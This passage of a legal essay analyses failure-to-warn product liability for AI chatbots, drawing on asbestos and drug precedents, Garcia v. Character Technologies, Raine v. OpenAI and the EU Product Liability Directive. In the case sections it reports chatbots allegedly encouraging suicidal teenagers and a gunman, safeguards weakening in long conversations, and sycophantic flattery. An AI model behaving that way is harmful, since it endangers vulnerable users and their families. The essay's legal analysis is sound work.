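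The judges reasoned that manufacturers could spread the cost of injuries through their prices, whereas a sick worker could not. They expected companies to do more safety research if they had to pay for undiscovered hazards. They also wanted to spare juries from hearing experts speculate about what somebody might have discovered decades earlier.

The argument about prices is weak for an unknown danger, because a company can't include a cost it doesn't know about in its prices. Later customers have to pay for the injuries of earlier ones, and only if the company survives. Johns-Manville filed for bankruptcy the month after the ruling because of the asbestos claims against it. The argument about research is stronger, because nobody can tell in advance which dangers are undiscoverable. A company that has to pay for injuries from any danger, discoverable or not, has a reason to keep looking, even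 though research can't find the truly undiscoverable ones.

Two years later, in *Feldman v. Lederle Laboratories*, the same court limited *Beshada* to its own circumstances. Carol Ann Feldman's teeth had turned grey after she took the antibiotic Declomycin as a small child. The court held that a drug company had to warn only about dangers it knew or should have known about. However, the company had to prove that information about the danger had not been available, and it had to warn as soon as reasonably possible after learning of the danger.

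In the California case *Anderson v. Owens-Corning Fiberglas Corp*, brought by a former shipyard worker with asbestosis, Justice Panelli (1991) wrote for the majority that a company is liable for failing to warn of a risk only if it knew of the risk or could have known of it from the science of the time. Otherwise, the company would become the "virtual insurer" of its product's safe use. Justice Broussard agreed, since nobody can warn of a risk that science has not discovered, but he stressed that the ruling covered only claims about missing warnings. Injured people could still sue over a defective design, the Los Angeles Times (1991) reported.

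Justice Mosk feared that the court was retreating from strict liability, the rule that a maker pays for a defect even if the maker was careful. California had pioneered that rule in 1963. Under *Anderson*, a company still can't escape strict liability for a knowable danger by arguing that a sensible manager would have left it off the label. Five years after *Anderson*, Mosk wrote the opinion that applied its rule to prescription drugs.

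Most American courts now hold a company liable for failing to warn of a danger only if the danger was at least knowable. That seems right for warnings, because a company can't describe a danger that nobody could have found. Under *Feldman*, the company has to prove that the danger was unknowable. This rule would suit AI especially well, since the developer has the test results and the conversation records. California's standard jury instructions instead require the injured person to prove that the danger was known or knowable.

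### What a chatbot company could have known

Asbestos diseases usually take decades to appear, while a chatbot company can run its product a million times before release. For example, nobody had foreseen calculator hacking. At the rate OpenAI measured for GPT-5.4, a sample of 10,000 replies under realistic conditions would have had about a 97% chance of containing at least one case, though somebody would still have had to recognise it as a problem.

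Few chatbot behaviours are therefore unknowable in the sense that the asbestos companies meant. The two sides will usually argue about how much testing the company should have done. To have a 95% chance of seeing a failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations, a company would need to run about 30 million realistic tests. If each test cost one cent to run and grade, the total would be $300,000, which a large developer could easily afford but a start-up might not.

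A chatbot's effects on people are harder to discover than its behaviour. A transcript can show that a chatbot encouraged a lonely teenager to confide in it, but not that the teenager stopped seeing friends three months later. A court would have to consider both the company's tests and what psychologists and doctors knew about such relationships at the time.

### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, killed himself in February 2024 after ten months of talking to characters on the companion app Character.AI. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the app's maker, Character Technologies, along with its two founders and Google. In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway of the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida let most of Garcia's claims proceed in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Judges assume at that stage that a plaintiff's allegations are true, so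 Conway did not decide what had happened.

Garcia alleged that the defendants had known of the dangers before Character.AI existed. In 2021 Google had refused to release an earlier chatbot that the founders worked on, citing its safety and fairness policies. Google employees had raised concerns that users might read too much meaning into a chatbot's words. Yet until August 2024 Character.AI had a reassuring age rating of 12 and over, and the age rating is probably the only safety label that most parents look at.

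The defendants argued that Garcia's warning claim should fail because she had not shown that she restricted her son's technology, used parental controls or routinely read software warnings. Conway accepted that people can't blame an injury on a label's wording if they didn't read the label or already knew the risk. But Conway knew of no authority requiring a plaintiff to describe a history of obeying warnings. Garcia's statement that she would have kept her son off the app was enough for the claim to proceed.

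Other facts in the complaint make that statement believable. Sewell's parents had noticed the change in him, taken him to a therapist and confiscated his phone. The therapist didn't know about Character.AI and thought social media was the cause. A specific warning to parents might have drawn all three adults' attention to Character.AI.

The defendants also argued that Character.AI was a service, so product law did not apply to it. Conway treated it as a product where Garcia's claims concerned the app's design, such as its lack of age checks and its characters' human mannerisms, but not where they concerned the ideas the characters expressed. Her definition would cover a warning that the app imitates a human friend, but it is less clear that a company has to warn about a particular character's opinions.

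The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury ever considered whether a warning would have helped.

### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, killed himself on 11 April 2025 after months of confiding in ChatGPT. The *First Amended Complaint*, filed for his parents by the law firm Edelson PC, alleges that OpenAI failed to warn about psychological dependence, harmful content, the limits of its safety features and special dangers to vulnerable minors. The table shows the complaint's main evidence of what OpenAI knew.

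| Date | Event, according to the complaint |
|---|---|
| May 2024 | OpenAI replaces a rule to refuse self-harm content with instructions to offer support and crisis resources but not to "change or quit the conversation" |
| Before April 2025 | OpenAI's software flags 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm, 23 of them with over 90% confidence |
| 7 August 2025 | OpenAI publishes test results in which GPT-4o handles self-harm instructions correctly 100% of the time with single prompts, but 73.5% of the time in longer exchanges |
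| 26 August 2025 | The parents sue, and OpenAI writes that its safeguards can weaken in long conversations |

The claim about safety features is the most specific. An OpenAI spokesperson acknowledged that the company had "learned over time" that safeguards can become less reliable in long interactions, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Sued Over ChatGPT's Role in California Teen's Suicide* (2025). The statement doesn't show whether the company had learned this before Adam died, and neither do the test results, because OpenAI published them four months after his death. The results may also exaggerate the effect of conversation length, if the longer test contained harder requests.

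Under *Anderson*, though, the parents don't have to prove that OpenAI already knew about the weakness. They can argue that it was knowable, since testing a chatbot with several messages in a row requires no new science. A company with the results of such tests could have written a useful warning: "ChatGPT's protections can weaken in long conversations. Check how long your child spends on it, and what they talk about."

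That warning would have had to reach a parent. The complaint alleges that adequate warnings would have let Adam's parents monitor or prevent his use, and would have made Adam himself more sceptical. A line on a teenager's screen would probably not have alerted his parents, and the banner experiment with flattering chatbots gives little reason to expect that it would have made him much more sceptical.

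In early 2026 a San Francisco judge grouped the case with similar lawsuits. The Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026) reported 13 cases, while the National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) reported 12. According to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), five of the eight suits in the original request concern deaths, but only two of the people who died were minors. Warnings to parents would not have helped the adults, the oldest of whom was 48.

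The litigation is still at an early stage, and as of early December 2026 no judge appears to have ruled on the warning claims in the coordinated cases. In August a new judge, Ethan Schulman, approved a leadership team for the plaintiffs' lawyers (MLex, *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases*, 2026). In October Tech Justice Law, a non-profit, announced three more suits against OpenAI.

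In April a federal judge refused to dismiss or pause a related suit over a man who killed his mother and himself, according to the Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). The judge decided only that the suit could run alongside the state cases.

### How companies use their terms and disclaimers

OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Adam's death. In its answer to the lawsuit, quoted by Asianet Newsable, the company wrote that he had had suicidal thoughts for years before using ChatGPT and that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. OpenAI also cited its terms of service, which restrict use by under-18s, forbid use for self-harm, and make users agree to use ChatGPT at their "sole risk" and not to treat its output as their only source of truth.

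The 100 referrals are OpenAI's best argument against the warning claim. If Adam did not act on that many messages about getting help, a jury may doubt that another warning would have helped him. But the same fact supports the family's separate claim that the design was defective, because a company whose warnings have failed 100 times has good reason to try another safeguard.

The terms are a weaker defence. A reminder that answers may be untrue does not warn anyone about emotional dependence. A ban on discussing self-harm also suggests that OpenAI foresaw such discussions, which makes it harder to call them unexpected misuse. PC Gamer reports that the family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, objected that OpenAI was blaming Adam for using ChatGPT in the way it was built to work.

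Treating the terms as a contract may not protect the company much. California courts have held since 1963 that a manufacturer can't use contract terms to define its own responsibility for defective products. Minors can also cancel many of their contracts, as Garcia did on behalf of her son.

The user isn't always the person who needs the warning. A woman is suing OpenAI over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman. OpenAI replied that it could not have known his plans and had no legal duty to give a warning that might have stopped him, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. A label on ChatGPT would not have helped the victims, because they weren't the ones reading it.

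Law360's *Google Sued Over Claims Its School AI Fueled Suicide Plot* reports that the parents of a 13-year-old allege Google's Gemini harmed her through a laptop her school issued. A school in that position probably needs the detailed warning before it hands out the laptops, and the parents need a shorter one.

### The European Union's Product Liability Directive

The European Union's *Directive 2024/2853* (2024) replaces a 1985 law and makes clear that software, including AI systems, is a product. It covers products that first go on sale or into use after 9 December 2026, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*. An injured person must prove a defect, damage and a link between them, but not that the company was careless. Damage includes medically recognised harm to mental health.

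A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts have to consider the product's labelling and instructions, its foreseeable use, the needs of its intended users and its ability to keep learning after release. A label that advertises a chatbot as safe for teenagers can therefore count against the company, because it entitles the public to expect more safety from the chatbot.

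According to the directive's preamble, warnings cannot make an otherwise defective product safe, and a company cannot avoid liability by listing every conceivable side effect. If a chatbot encourages suicidal users, a notice that it may do so would not cure the defect. American courts often reach a similar result through a separate claim over the design, while the directive gives courts this guidance directly for deciding whether a product is defective.

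The directive keeps a defence that lets a company escape liability if the state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. The test is the most advanced knowledge available, so a company is not excused for ignoring published research. Member states may remove the defence under certain conditions, as Finland and Luxembourg did under the old law.

| Question | California | EU directive |
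|---|---|---|
| Who pays for an undiscoverable danger? | The injured person, if the claim is about a missing warning | Usually the injured person, unless the country has removed the defence |
| Which period counts? | When the company made and distributed the product | Until the product leaves the company's control |
| Can contract terms exclude liability for injury? | Generally not under strict liability | No |

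The period of control matters most for AI because a chatbot on the company's servers stays under the company's control for as long as people use it, whereas a drill leaves its maker's control when the maker sells it. If a danger that nobody could have discovered at launch becomes discoverable six months later, the defence would no longer protect the company from liability for harm that happens after that.

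Another defence covers defects that arose after a product's release, but the directive removes it if the defect came from a software update under the company's control or from the lack of an update needed for safety. Had these rules applied in April 2025, OpenAI could not have defended the flattering update by showing that GPT-4o did not have the defect when it was first released. OpenAI would also have struggled to argue that the flattery was undiscoverable, because researchers had already published ways to measure sycophancy.

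Courts will have to decide whether a chatbot's answers are part of the product. The directive excludes information, such as the contents of an e-book, and a company may argue that the answers are information too. Courts will also have to decide which updates bring a chatbot released before the deadline under the new rules. A substantial modification counts as a new product, but a company and an injured user may disagree about whether a change in personality is substantial.

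### Whether liability rewards ignorance

A company that finds a danger through testing has to warn people or risk a lawsuit in which its own test results are evidence against it. Knowingly hiding the danger can also bring punitive damages. A cautious lawyer might therefore prefer that the company not run the test.

The strength of this incentive depends on the legal rule. Suppose a test costs $1 million and has a one in five chance of finding a danger. If the company finds one, it adds a warning, which prevents all the injuries but reduces sales by $5 million. If it doesn't test and the danger exists, users suffer $50 million of harm.

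| Rule | Expected cost of not testing | Expected cost of testing and warning |
|---|---|---|
| The company pays only for dangers it knew about | $0 | $2 million |
| It pays for dangers it could have discovered | $10 million | $2 million |
| It pays for those dangers, but victims recover only a tenth of their losses | $1 million | $2 million |

Under the first rule, a company can avoid liability by staying ignorant of a risk. The second removes that incentive, because the company pays for what a test would have found whether or not it ran one. American courts generally use the second rule, which is the main answer to the worry that failure-to-warn law discourages testing. But that answer depends on victims being able to recover their losses. With these numbers, testing saves the company money only if victims recover more than a fifth of their losses, and many won't, because they can't prove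 that a warning would have helped or never connect the injury with the product.

American courts have long been willing to blame people for failing to find out about a danger. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) cites a 1932 ruling against the owner of a tugboat that had no working radio receiver. Few tugs carried one then, but a receiver cost little compared with the cargo at stake and would have picked up the storm forecast. By the same reasoning, an AI company could be negligent for skipping an inexpensive test even if its competitors skip it too.

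Kierans and colleagues also argue that good safety records reduce a company's liability. They cite research on nuclear security in which judges, lawyers and insurers said that thorough documentation could do this. They contrast such documentation with the practice of Japan's nuclear industry before the Fukushima disaster, where other researchers found "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge. The argument is plausible for a company that acts on what it finds, but if a company records a danger and then ignores it, the records will increase its liability.

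The Raine case shows why companies may still hesitate to test their systems and publish the results. The family's lawyers took the 73.5% figure from OpenAI's published tests. A competitor that had never tested long conversations would have given them less to quote, even though the law might hold it equally responsible.

A vague warning such as "This product may produce harmful outputs" costs nothing to print, reveals no test results and seems to cover every possible injury. If courts accept it, the company in the example has little reason to spend $2 million on testing and a proper warning. American courts can reject it by requiring a warning to convey the nature and seriousness of the danger, and such a warning has even less value under the EU directive. But specific warnings can also accumulate, because nobody sues a company for making a label too long.

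Kierans and colleagues suggest capping liability for companies that obtain certification, loosely following a 1957 American law on nuclear accidents. A cap would reward companies for investigating, but it would leave victims to bear any losses above it and weaken the incentive to prevent the worst accidents. *Feldman* suggests a simpler approach. If an AI company had to prove that it could not have discovered a danger, it would need records of a serious search.
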